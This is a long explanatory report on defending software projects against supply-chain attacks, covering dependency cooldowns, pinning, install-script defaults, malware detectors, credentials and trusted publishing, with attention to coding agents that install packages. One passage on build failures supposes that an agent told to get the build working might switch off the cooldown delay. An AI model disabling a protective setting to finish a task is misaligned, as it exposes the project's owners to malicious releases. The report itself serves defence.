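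Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks, dating from 2018 to the axios compromise, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. A three-day cooldown would have done as well as a seven-day one, because no known removal took longer than 2.5 days.

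Santos-Grueiro collected these attacks from public write-ups, so the sample probably favours malware that people noticed quickly. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, combined npm download counts with a broader source, the malware entries in GitHub's advisory database. In a talk in October, Tassio recommended a minimum age of eight days. The database includes many obscure packages that few people examine, which may explain the longer wait. For an agent that adds little-known packages, eight days may be the better minimum.

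A short cooldown also makes frequent updating much safer. The table covers the same hypothetical 10,000 projects, with a malicious release that stays public for six hours.

| Update routine | Projects that install the malicious release | Average wait for an ordinary repair |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, no cooldown | 83 | 15 days |
| Daily, no cooldown | 2,500 | 12 hours |
| Daily, three-day cooldown | 0 | 3.5 days |

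Daily updates with a cooldown, a waiting period before installing a new release, are better than monthly updates at both delivering fixes quickly and avoiding malicious releases. People who think coding agents amplify supply chain attacks and people who think agents speed up patching could both accept this routine, since projects would get fixes sooner than most do today and still avoid the attacks that registries stop within hours.

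### How popular projects use cooldowns

Few projects chose a cooldown while it was optional. Tanaka and colleagues studied the 1,462 of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (9.2 percent) adopted a cooldown between July 2025, when GitHub made the feature generally available, and the end of April 2026. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026. The axios attack on 31 March may have prompted some of the adoptions, but the study does not separate its effect from the general trend.

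Adopters received a median of 54 Dependabot pull requests in the ten months, against 19 for other projects, so they had more to gain from reducing the number. They also had about twice as many contributors and more often published a security policy (55 percent against 34 percent). All three factors were still associated with adoption after adjusting for other differences. These findings describe well-staffed projects, so they are weak evidence about small packages whose maintainers have no time to configure anything.

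The researchers read the commits, pull requests and linked issues to find out why each project had adopted a cooldown. They identified a motive in 92 cases, and 83 of those involved security. In 43 cases the immediate trigger was a warning from a linter, a program that checks configuration files for known problems.

Most adopters used a single delay. Projects can configure a cooldown separately for each package system they use, and Tanaka and colleagues counted 251 such configurations at the end of the study. Of these, 244 set a general delay, most often seven days (157 configurations, or 64.3 percent). The rest ranged from two to 42 days. Fewer than one in ten set a different delay for major, minor or bug-fix releases. When teams later changed the general delay, they always raised it from three or four days to seven, and several removed the separate delays they had started with.

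The popularity of a seven-day delay is poor evidence that seven days is the best length. By default, zizmor, the linter the researchers name most often, flags any Dependabot delay shorter than a week, so projects that followed its advice would naturally choose seven days. Tanaka and colleagues stress that they did not test whether any delay prevents attacks.

No project gave up on cooldowns altogether. The few removals were mostly temporary, either because Dependabot did not yet support the setting for some kind of package or because a team was investigating why pull requests had stopped. Five projects exempted particular dependencies, including packages that the same organisation maintained, which they considered less risky than strangers' code, and cryptographic libraries, for which they wanted fixes at once.

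GitHub's new default applies a three-day delay to projects that never chose whether to wait before installing new releases. No one yet knows how many projects will lengthen the delay, shorten it or opt out.

### The cost of staying behind

The evidence for fast updating comes mainly from projects that are months or years behind on updates. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 study, *Measuring Dependency Freshness in Software Systems*, which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as current ones. They also cite a 2018 study in which 81.5 percent of systems kept outdated dependencies. Teams that neglect updates may neglect other security work too, so outdated packages may not explain the whole fourfold difference.

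Old versions also spread through other people's packages. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) examined 1,077,946 npm packages and found that 21.6 percent had at least one known flaw somewhere in their dependency network. In Java's Maven registry, where developers usually fix an exact version, *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that 10 percent of library upgrades could have repaired known flaws if they had been published with current dependencies. The café's developer can't easily update such dependencies, because their versions are set in someone else's manifest.

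These are strong reasons to update regularly, but they hardly count against waiting three days. According to Datadog, the median production dependency is already 278 days behind its latest major version, and three more days would add about 1 percent to that delay. *Original Sin of npm* also found that half of all flaws took at least 71 months to become public after the first vulnerable version appeared. Most flaws had therefore been in use for years before anyone could install a fix.

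Delaying a fix by days matters when attackers move quickly after its release, and the number of flaws they can choose from has grown sharply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of the flaws. That share has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. The count covers all software, so only some of these flaws are in packages that an agent might install.

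An exemption for security updates removes much of this drawback. Developers then become the slower part of the process. In the projects that He and colleagues studied, they took 3.5 to 8.2 days on average to merge security pull requests that Dependabot had opened without delay. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that a cooldown does not protect against accidental flaws, which can go unnoticed long after the waiting period ends.

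### Free-riding, patient attackers and unannounced fixes

Paterson's main objection to waiting is both moral and practical. A project that waits relies on other people to install the release first, and if it is malicious, everyone else learns this only because those people were harmed. He calls these early users unpaid and unwitting testers. If everyone waited, the delay might also offer less protection, because fewer people would install a malicious release early and report it.

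Supporters of cooldowns reply that security companies and researchers detect most malicious releases. Woodruff's case for cooldowns depends on this. A release is public during the wait, so anyone can scan it without running it on a real project. The known attacks give both sides some support. StepSecurity detected the unauthorised Cline release 14 minutes after publication, but people noticed the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a victim's machine. Datadog also points out that scanners find only what their detection rules describe. Nobody has measured how many attacks would have been detected without any victims.

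Paterson's upload queue would avoid the problem by giving scanners time to check a release before anyone could install it. During the wait, the registry could publish the changes between versions, let volunteers test the new version and notify all the maintainers that a release was coming. Nobody would need to configure anything, and agents would have no setting to override. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition.

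A queue without exceptions would delay urgent fixes for every user, but if publishers could grant themselves exceptions, a thief with a stolen token could do the same. Paterson suggests that registries employ reviewers to speed up urgent releases and charge companies for the service. That would require a lot of staff at npm and PyPI, which have sometimes taken more than an hour to remove malware after the first report.

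Any fixed delay works less well against patient attackers. Sonatype argues that a release's age is a weak proxy for trust, since some malicious code stays inactive until it reaches the right target. GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a maintainer. Malicious code went unnoticed for 34 days in XZ Utils and for about seven weeks in event-stream. Both periods are longer than nearly all the delays that Tanaka and colleagues found.

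If many more projects waited three days, attackers would have a reason to write code that stayed dormant for four days. The release would still be visible, however. In most of these attacks, as Paterson notes, the entire release was unauthorised, so a maintainer who sees an unfamiliar version number can raise the alarm whatever the code does. Delayed malware helps an insider such as Jia Tan much more than it helps an outsider with a stolen token. A longer cooldown would be a burdensome defence against insiders because it would have to last for months.

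A cooldown mainly delays security fixes that arrive without an advisory. A maintainer may fix a flaw in an ordinary bug-fix release without realising that it affects security, or may publish the advisory a week later. Until an advisory appears, a bot has no reason to treat the release as urgent, but attackers can compare the old and new versions and work out what changed.

Tool makers have reduced this drawback but not removed it. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot, Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can all lift the delay once an advisory appears. Willison, who recommended Woodruff's essay on his blog, accepts that every hour of delay can matter when an upgrade contains a security fix, and his answer is to watch release notes and advisories closely. That is realistic for a few important packages but much less so for the hundreds that an ordinary project installs.

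Cooldowns can also break builds. Classmethod describes failures that occur when Dependabot puts a version in the lockfile that is too new for pnpm's delay setting. The team can exempt the package, switch off the delay, or rerun the build later, after a wait of up to 48 hours. Switching off the delay takes the least work but removes the protection it provides. A hurried developer, or an agent told to get the build working, might choose it.

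### Agents that must take the newest release

YUL, the check by Sharma and colleagues that stops agents from writing outdated versions, requires agents to allow the latest release, however new it is.

The two rules sometimes conflict, but they can also work together. If an agent runs `npm install date-labels` without a version number, YUL allows the command, and npm can apply its own cooldown and pick an older release. YUL also accepts a wide version range, such as `pandas>=2` for Python's data-analysis package, because the range includes the latest version. The package manager can still choose a release that has been public for longer.

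YUL and a cooldown clash when the agent names an exact version. Suppose `date-labels` 1.5.0 came out this morning and 1.4.0 is a month old. If the agent writes 1.4.0, YUL blocks it and tells the agent to use 1.5.0. A strict cooldown then blocks 1.5.0, so the agent can install neither version until the wait ends. pnpm's loose default is worse, because it installs the new version when no other version matches. The agent would then bypass the cooldown just by following YUL's instruction.

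A small change to YUL's definition of "latest" would resolve this. The check could require the newest release that has been public for at least three days. If that release has a known flaw, the agent would instead have to take the nearest repaired version at once. The main npm and PyPI records include publication times, so a tool could look these up along with the version numbers.

A short cooldown would remove little of YUL's benefit. The agents in the study mostly chose versions that were years or whole major versions out of date, and a rule that accepted three-day-old releases would still have corrected those mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also describe an earlier check by Bagmar and Saraf that blocks versions with known vulnerabilities but accepts old ones without known flaws. That check would work with a cooldown unchanged. Nobody has yet tested agents with both rules active.

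### When waiting pays

The choice comes down to two risks. Waiting pays when

*p* × *L*m > *q* × *L*v

Here *p* is the chance that a release is malicious and someone catches it during the delay, and *L*m is the loss from installing it. *q* is the chance that the release contains an unannounced fix for a flaw that attackers exploit against the project during the delay, and *L*v is the resulting loss. The sum excludes announced fixes because the project installs them immediately.

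Suppose the café is considering a three-day cooldown. The following values are assumptions, although three of them draw on published figures.

- One release in 50,000 is malicious. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 established npm packages that attackers had hijacked in about three and a half years. Compared with the roughly 1.1 million packages in *Original Sin of npm*, that is about one package in 2,300 each year. If a package publishes 20 releases a year and an attack adds one malicious release, about one release in 46,000 is malicious.
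- The cooldown catches 40 malicious releases out of 41, as in Santos-Grueiro's sample. That makes *p* about 19.5 in a million.
- One ordinary release in 50 contains an unannounced security fix. Attackers exploit 1.4 percent of the flaws, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that they use an exploited flaw against the café during those three days. That makes *q* about 2.8 in a million.
- Either kind of attack costs the café $100,000.

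With these values, the expected loss per release is $1.95 without the delay and $0.28 with it. Delaying has the lower expected loss unless an exploited flaw would cost about seven times as much as a malicious release. The other rows of the table change one or two assumptions.

| Assumed situation | *p* × *L*m | *q* × *L*v | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $1.95 | $0.28 | Wait |
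| Attackers are ten times as likely to exploit an unannounced fix in time | $1.95 | $2.80 | Install at once |
| The same, but the agent's machine holds keys that raise *L*m to $1 million | $19.51 | $2.80 | Wait |
| Starting values, but a sealed container lowers *L*m to $10,000 | $0.20 | $0.28 | Install at once |

The second row is the most serious challenge to cooldowns. If AI makes it easy to compare versions and turn an unannounced security fix into an attack within hours, *q* will rise. No study cited here estimates how often this happens. The last two rows show why the best delay depends on the agent's access. An agent that can publish packages has a strong reason to wait, while one that works in a container without secrets can update sooner with less risk.

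The same calculation helps decide how long to wait. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, a one-day wait catches 36 of the 41 releases, and waiting two more days catches another four. With the starting values, the first day saves about $1.76 per release, while the second and third save about 10 cents each. Each day of waiting costs about 9 cents, so the third day is barely worthwhile, and days four to seven add cost without catching anything. Slower detection of obscure malware, as in Tassio's data, would favour a longer wait.

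A team could reasonably require a much longer wait for a package that is new to the registry than for an update to `date-labels`, because most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages. If the café's agent wants to add a calendar package first released yesterday, the site has no earlier version to repair, so *q* is zero and waiting only delays the work. But age alone would not make the package safe, because an attacker can register a name that language models tend to invent and leave it there for months.

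## Which other safeguards would have stopped the known attacks?

A cooldown would have kept out most of the hijacked releases described so far, but not XZ Utils, where malicious code went unnoticed for 34 days. Other safeguards fix the versions a project uses, stop packages from running code during installation, detect malware, limit what it can reach, or control who can publish. None of them would have stopped every known attack. Lockfiles take little effort and would have kept out several of the malicious releases. Valid provenance records have been a poor sign of safety, because malicious releases carried them in at least four attacks between May and August 2026.

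### Exact versions and lockfiles

Security guides often advise developers to pin their dependencies, which means listing an exact version such as `1.4.0` in the manifest instead of a range. If the café's developer pins `date-labels` to `1.4.0`, that manifest entry can't bring in a malicious 1.4.1. The pin doesn't affect `zone-table`, because the maintainers of `date-labels` choose the version range for it.

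In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured how much protection such pins give. They took 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects and had npm work out what each would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones in its finished product, so its developers could pin only a small share of what they installed.

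| Average per project | Original version ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency links that accept new releases | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the starting date | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Direct dependencies that were out of date | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning closed only about 1 percent of the links through which a malicious release could arrive, while the number of dependencies with known flaws rose by 27 percent. The result also depended on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of open links in a project with *n* packages by about

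0.595 × *n*⁰·⁰⁸⁴

Pinning reduces the number of open links by 28 percent for a project with 10 packages and by 12 percent for one with 100, but increases it by about 6 percent for one with 1,000. The researchers put the turning point at 498 packages, and 26 percent of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

Pinning can backfire in npm because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose the café pins `date-labels` to 1.4.0 and also uses a booking package that needs 1.5.0 or later. Without the pin, npm could install one copy that suits both. With the pin, it installs two, and each can bring in further packages through open version ranges. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so the pin would cause a conflict that the developer has to resolve.

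The simulation assumes that nobody updates the pinned versions by hand for a year, so it overstates the number of known flaws for a team that uses an update bot. It also counts opportunities for a malicious release to get in, although few of those packages will ever have one.

Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, reached a similar conclusion about old flaws in npm, PyPI and Rust's package system. Among outdated and vulnerable dependencies, the most common kind of version entry was a range that allows new minor versions, partly because many developers use such ranges, which are npm's default. When the researchers estimated how likely each kind of entry was to become outdated or vulnerable over time, ranges that allow minor versions were the least likely to leave a project with a vulnerable dependency, and ranges that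 also allow major versions were the least likely to leave it with an outdated one.

Neither study's findings count against lockfiles, which pin the versions of transitive dependencies as well as direct ones. He, Vasilescu and Kästner recommend that anyone building an application store its lockfile with the code, as 44 percent of the GitHub projects did. But somebody then has to decide when to update each of several hundred packages, and the lockfile format makes it hard to update or review them one at a time.

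The researchers also simulated a way to share that work. In their model, an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages affects 1.93 percent of all npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-placed packages pin their dependencies and review every update, that average falls by 30 percent. npm doesn't let those packages pass their lockfiles on to users, but if it did, the average would fall by 76 percent. These are upper limits, because the simulated reviewers act at once and recognise every malicious update. Even so, paying 100 teams to review updates is more realistic than persuading millions of developers to do it.

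Build pipelines need a different kind of pin, one that names an exact code revision, because the version label on a build step can be moved to different code. Security consultant Christian Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, explains that the Trivy attackers moved existing labels to malicious code in March 2026. A cooldown would not have stopped this, because no new version came out, but projects that named an exact revision kept the clean code. On 24 June an attacker did the same to 23 labels of `codfish/semantic-release-action`, a step that publishes new releases. An exact revision protects a project only until someone changes it. In the Trivy case, update bots proposed the compromised revisions and people merged them.

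### Install scripts off by default

npm 12, which came out on 8 July 2026, runs a dependency's install script only if the project allows it. The best evidence for this default comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, who collected 6,420 malicious npm releases. In 72 percent of them, the attacker used an install script. In 21 percent, the script entry was the only malicious part, and the package's JavaScript files were clean. Earlier research that they cite found install scripts in only 2.2 percent of npm packages, so the default blocks the most common entry point for malware and leaves nearly all legitimate packages alone.

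The remaining 28 percent of the malicious releases didn't need an install script. In the AsyncAPI attack of July 2026, the harmful code ran when a program loaded the package, according to Microsoft. npm's setting also has no effect on Python packages. In April 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of xinference, a PyPI package, and Schneider reports that the harmful code ran whenever a program imported the package. Nearly all the sample dates from before npm 12, so the share that uses install scripts may be different now.

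In this release, npm also blocks dependencies from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses unless the project permits them, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. It still runs the project's own scripts.

Blocking install scripts mainly disrupts packages that have to compile a component for the user's machine. npm 12 blocks those builds even when the package declares no script, and Stephane Robert's blog warns that this will break build pipelines that depend on them. Someone then has to decide which packages to trust. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) told developers a month in advance that version 11.16.0 already showed warnings for everything the new version would block. The rival package manager pnpm made the same change in January 2025, so the disruption is evidently manageable.

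### Malware detectors and blockers

A malware detector examines a package and flags it if it looks harmful. Detection is difficult because harmful and ordinary packages use the same functions. For example, code that sends data to a server might be reporting a crash or stealing a key.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors, some in several variants, on their malicious releases and on 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows five of the results. Recall is the share of malicious releases that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged packages that were malicious.

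| Detector | How it decides | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (without running the code) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| GuardDog | Written rules, some of which trace where data goes | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Statistical patterns learned from older malware | 65.6% | 99.9% |
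| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 98.2% |

IntelGuard and SocketAI ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the large difference in recall came from the information and instructions each system gave the model. The researchers had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description, and the result may not apply to Socket's commercial service.

These precision figures would be far lower in practice, because almost half of the test packages were malicious. IntelGuard raised false alarms on 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or about 1.5 percent. If one release in 50,000 is malicious, as in the cooldown example, a million releases would include 20 malicious ones. IntelGuard would catch about 19 of them and also flag nearly 15,000 harmless releases, so only about one alarm in 790 would be real.

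Requiring two detectors to agree reduces this problem. When Guo and colleagues counted only packages that both GuardDog and IntelGuard flagged, false alarms fell to about 29, while recall fell to 86 percent. At that rate, a million releases would still produce about 4,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because popular packages set off more false alarms than average ones. Malware is much more common among new packages than among updates. A registry can use detectors to choose what its staff examine first, but blocking every flagged release would delay thousands of legitimate ones.

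GuardDog took 2.6 seconds to screen an average package, while SocketAI took almost two and a half minutes. Guo and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every package and using a language model only on the ones it flags.

Some detectors also lose accuracy as malware changes. SAP's decision tree caught 87 percent of the malicious releases from 2021 but only 39 percent of those from 2023. The researchers found that malware had become simpler over that period and looked more like ordinary code. IntelGuard stayed above 91 percent throughout.

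The test may overstate how well the detectors work. Attackers often publish the same code under many package names, so a detector that catches one copy usually catches them all. To confirm that a package was malicious, the experts mostly examined code that GuardDog or another tested detector had flagged. And in 80 percent of the malicious releases, the attackers made no attempt to hide what the code did.

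Install-time blockers, such as the two Sharma and colleagues name, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, check each installation against a database of known malware and refuse any package on it. They work the same way whether a person or an agent runs the command, but they can't block a malicious release until someone has added it to the database. In the axios attack, a blocker that relied on the first outside warning would have been too late for the earliest victims, but it could have protected those who installed the release in the remaining two and a quarter hours.

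### Checks on an agent's install commands

Agents are poor at noticing a dangerous installation by themselves. In July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested four agent programs with seven models in 12 scenarios. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports that no combination of program and model noticed when a package version had known flaws. Whether agents detected an attack depended on both the program and the model, so a model that does well in one coding tool may not do well in another.

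Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a check that runs before an agent's install command. It blocks a package if the name is misspelled or doesn't exist, the source is untrusted, or the version has known flaws. Sharma and colleagues report that it caught 10 of the 11 scenarios used to test it. Looking these facts up is evidently more reliable than depending on a model to spot the problems, as the tests of YUL also showed.

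Such a check could make ordinary work safer. In the pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied, agents introduced 924 dependencies with known flaws, and a fixed version already existed for 87 percent of them. If the check had covered every package system, it could have directed agents to a safer version in about 800 cases.

The check by Bagmar and Saraf covers much less than that, because it examines only commands for pip, Python's installer, and not versions that an agent writes into a manifest. Its criteria also don't identify a new malicious release that has the right name, comes from the official registry and has no recorded flaw, as was the case with the axios and LiteLLM releases when they came out. The researchers devised the 11 scenarios themselves, so a score of 10 out of 11 doesn't mean the check would stop 91 percent of real attacks.

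### Sandboxes, network limits and short-lived credentials

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and servers a program can reach. Malicious code can still run in it but has less to steal. In the axios attack, the same malicious package ran in build pipelines belonging to Backstage and OpenAI. Backstage's sandboxed job had nothing valuable to steal, while OpenAI had to replace the certificate for its Mac applications.

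Some sandboxes can also undo an agent's changes to files. Sharma and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Yan that takes a snapshot of the files before each risky command and restores it if the command does damage. This helps when an agent deletes something by mistake, but it can't undo the theft of a key that malware has already copied.

Network limits restrict where a program can send data. The café's agent needs to reach npm and its own code repository, and a firewall could block everything else. But the list of permitted servers often has to include GitHub, which is where malware in the Nx and codfish attacks sent the secrets it stole. In those cases, a network limit would probably have helped less than keeping the secrets away from the job.

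Stolen credentials are less useful to a thief if they grant narrow access and expire soon. npm no longer accepts its oldest kind of publishing token, and since February 2026 new tokens that can publish have lasted at most 90 days, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*. ReversingLabs also mentions GitHub's move to tokens that expire after seven days. A token stolen at a random point in its life works for another 45 days on average if it lasts 90 days, and for another three and a half if it lasts seven.

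Cline failed to revoke a token on 9 February 2026, and an intruder used it on 17 February. A seven-day token issued by 9 February would have expired by the 16th, while a 90-day token might have had weeks left.

Automatic expiry also helps because people overlook credentials during an emergency. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, noticed suspicious activity on 11 May 2026, the day of the TanStack attack, and replaced many of its GitHub tokens but missed one. Schneider reports that the attackers used that token to keep reading the company's repositories and demanded a ransom five days later.

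Short-lived tokens need regular maintenance, since a pipeline stops publishing when its token expires. Gooding (2026) explains in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that with the release of npm 12, GitHub also began to phase out tokens that skip the second step of two-factor login, which normally confirms a person's identity. An automated job can't complete that step, so maintainers who want automatic releases increasingly need a way to publish without a stored token.

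### Trusted publishing and provenance

One safeguard is trusted publishing, in which a maintainer tells the registry which repository and build job may publish a package. When the job runs, it proves its identity, and the registry gives it a short-lived credential that works only for that package. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* likens the configuration to a policy on who may publish what, and from where. npm also automatically creates a provenance record for the release, unless the source code is private.

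Trusted publishing can prevent attacks like the one on Microsoft's `durabletask` package, which has about 400,000 downloads a month. On 19 May 2026, someone uploaded three malicious versions directly to PyPI within 35 minutes. The project's repository contained no matching build. Schneider infers that the attacker had stolen a publishing token or taken over an account, and notes that the project did not use trusted publishing. Microsoft withdrew the versions within about two hours. Jeff Williams, a security expert interviewed by ReversingLabs, calls trusted publishing the biggest recent improvement because it removes long-lived tokens, but says it doesn't address malicious insiders or compromised maintainers.

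Trusted publishing is also unavailable to some publishers. At launch, npm supported it only on machines hosted by GitHub or GitLab, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Maintainers who build elsewhere have to keep using tokens. Until September 2026, npm also accepted only one configuration per package, so some projects with separate jobs for stable and test releases kept a long-lived token for one of them. The OpenJS Foundation still considers manual publishing, with a person confirming each release, suitable for security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers, but warns that it can slow down larger teams.

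The more serious limit is that trusted publishing moves trust from the token to the build job. If an attacker can influence that job, the registry accepts the result and signs a truthful record of it. This happened repeatedly in the summer of 2026:

- TanStack, May: all 84 malicious versions came from the project's own pipeline. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) describes this as the first documented worm to spread in packages with valid signed provenance.
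- Red Hat, June: more than 30 packages had valid provenance, and Proulx found that every trust control along the way had accepted them.
- AsyncAPI, July: the project's normal release jobs published the malicious packages from source code that nobody had authorised, according to Microsoft.
- `openapi-react-query-codegen`, August: all ten malicious versions had valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.

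The August case is the clearest test, because the attacker didn't need a stolen npm token or a hijacked maintainer account. The package generates code for websites and has about 150,000 downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*. The ten versions appeared within 21 minutes on 28 August. Eight of them contained code for stealing credentials, which is probably why Wiz's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) counts eight malicious versions instead of ten. Wiz reports that they were available for about three hours, during which the package would have had about 2,700 downloads at its usual rate. Anyone who asked for the latest version in that time would have received a malicious one.

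Kennedy (2026) found in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen* that the malware also tried to publish itself in other registries. Socket published its warning 49 minutes after the first version appeared. Nothing in the provenance looked suspicious to users, but an install-time blocker with current data could have protected them for most of the three-hour attack.

Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* discusses attacks launched from temporary branches, such as the one on Red Hat's packages. It recommends an optional setting that ties publishing to a protected environment, where the project can restrict which branches may release. Many maintainers leave that setting blank. The post also points out that provenance does not show whether anyone authorised a build.

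The malicious Nx and Cline releases had no provenance record, and a missing record can be more informative than a valid one. A tool that refused releases without provenance when earlier versions had it would have caught the Cline release, but it would also have to handle projects that change how they publish.

Trusted publishing also had its own flaw, the one Bloom Security found. Adebayo reports that it left more than 1,500 npm packages, with about 10 million downloads in total, open to unauthorised releases. That is fewer than 7,000 downloads each on average, so most were probably minor packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026.

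GitHub has since added staged publishing, which keeps a release submitted by a build job private until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced on 3 September that maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan has finished. Trusted publishing set up after that date uses staging by default, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*, while configurations from before 20 May still publish directly unless someone changes them.

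This step addresses the weakness that the summer attacks exploited, because a maintainer would see a release that nobody on the project had planned. It makes automatic releases somewhat less convenient. Its benefit will depend on how many established packages adopt it, since the new default does not apply to them.

### Six attacks compared

The table assumes each safeguard was in place before the attack. For trusted publishing, that means the package's publisher used it and had turned off publishing by token. The lockfile row assumes nobody updated the file during the attack. "Stopped" means the safeguard would have kept the malicious code out of a project that used it, and "limited" means it would have protected only some projects or reduced the damage.

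The table lists no successes for human review because these attackers either published without a review or had already gained a maintainer's authority. Human review did stop the malicious pull request in the UK AISI test of July 2026. That code never reached a release, so most of the other safeguards were never tested against it.

| Safeguard | XZ Utils (2024) | Cline (February 2026) | Trivy (March 2026) | LiteLLM (March 2026) | axios (March 2026) | `openapi-react-query-codegen` (August 2026) |
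|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version or older lockfile | Stopped: stable Linux editions kept an older version | Limited: a lockfile covers projects, not tools installed separately | Limited: exact revisions held until people merged bots' updates | Stopped: the official image with fixed versions was unaffected | Stopped: the lockfile kept the earlier release | Stopped: the lockfile kept the earlier release |
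| Three-day cooldown | No effect: unnoticed for 34 days | Stopped: available for under 8 hours | No effect: attackers moved existing labels | Stopped: available for at most 2 hours 32 minutes | Stopped: available for under 3 hours | Stopped: available for about 3 hours |
| npm install scripts off | No effect: not an npm package | Stopped: an install script added OpenClaw | No effect: the build step itself was malicious | No effect: a PyPI package | Stopped: the malware started from an install script | Unknown: it had three separate triggers at installation |
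| Malware detector or blocker | No effect: a person found it after 34 days | Limited: StepSecurity detected it after 14 minutes | Unknown: the detector study covered only npm packages | Limited: PyPI's first report came after 79 minutes | Limited: the first infections came before any warning | Limited: Socket's warning came after 49 minutes |
| Bagmar and Saraf's install check | No effect: not installed with pip | No effect: not installed with pip | No effect: build steps have no install command | No effect: right name, official registry and no recorded flaw | No effect: not installed with pip | No effect: not installed with pip |
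| Sandbox and narrow credentials | Unknown: no known intrusion used the backdoor | Limited: fewer rights would have closed the suspected way in | Limited: a job without LiteLLM's token could not have exposed it | Limited: the malware collected credentials | Limited: Backstage's isolated job had nothing valuable to steal | Limited: the malware collected credentials |
| Trusted publishing and provenance | No effect: the attacker was an authorised maintainer | Stopped: the intruder needed a publishing token | No effect: the code did not come through a package registry | Stopped: the attackers used an exposed publishing token | Unknown: the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer and account | No effect: all ten versions had valid provenance |
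| Human review of changes | No effect: the attacker could approve changes | No effect: the intruder published directly | No effect: people merged the compromised revisions | No effect: the attackers published directly | No effect: the attackers published directly | No effect: the releases came out without a maintainer's account |
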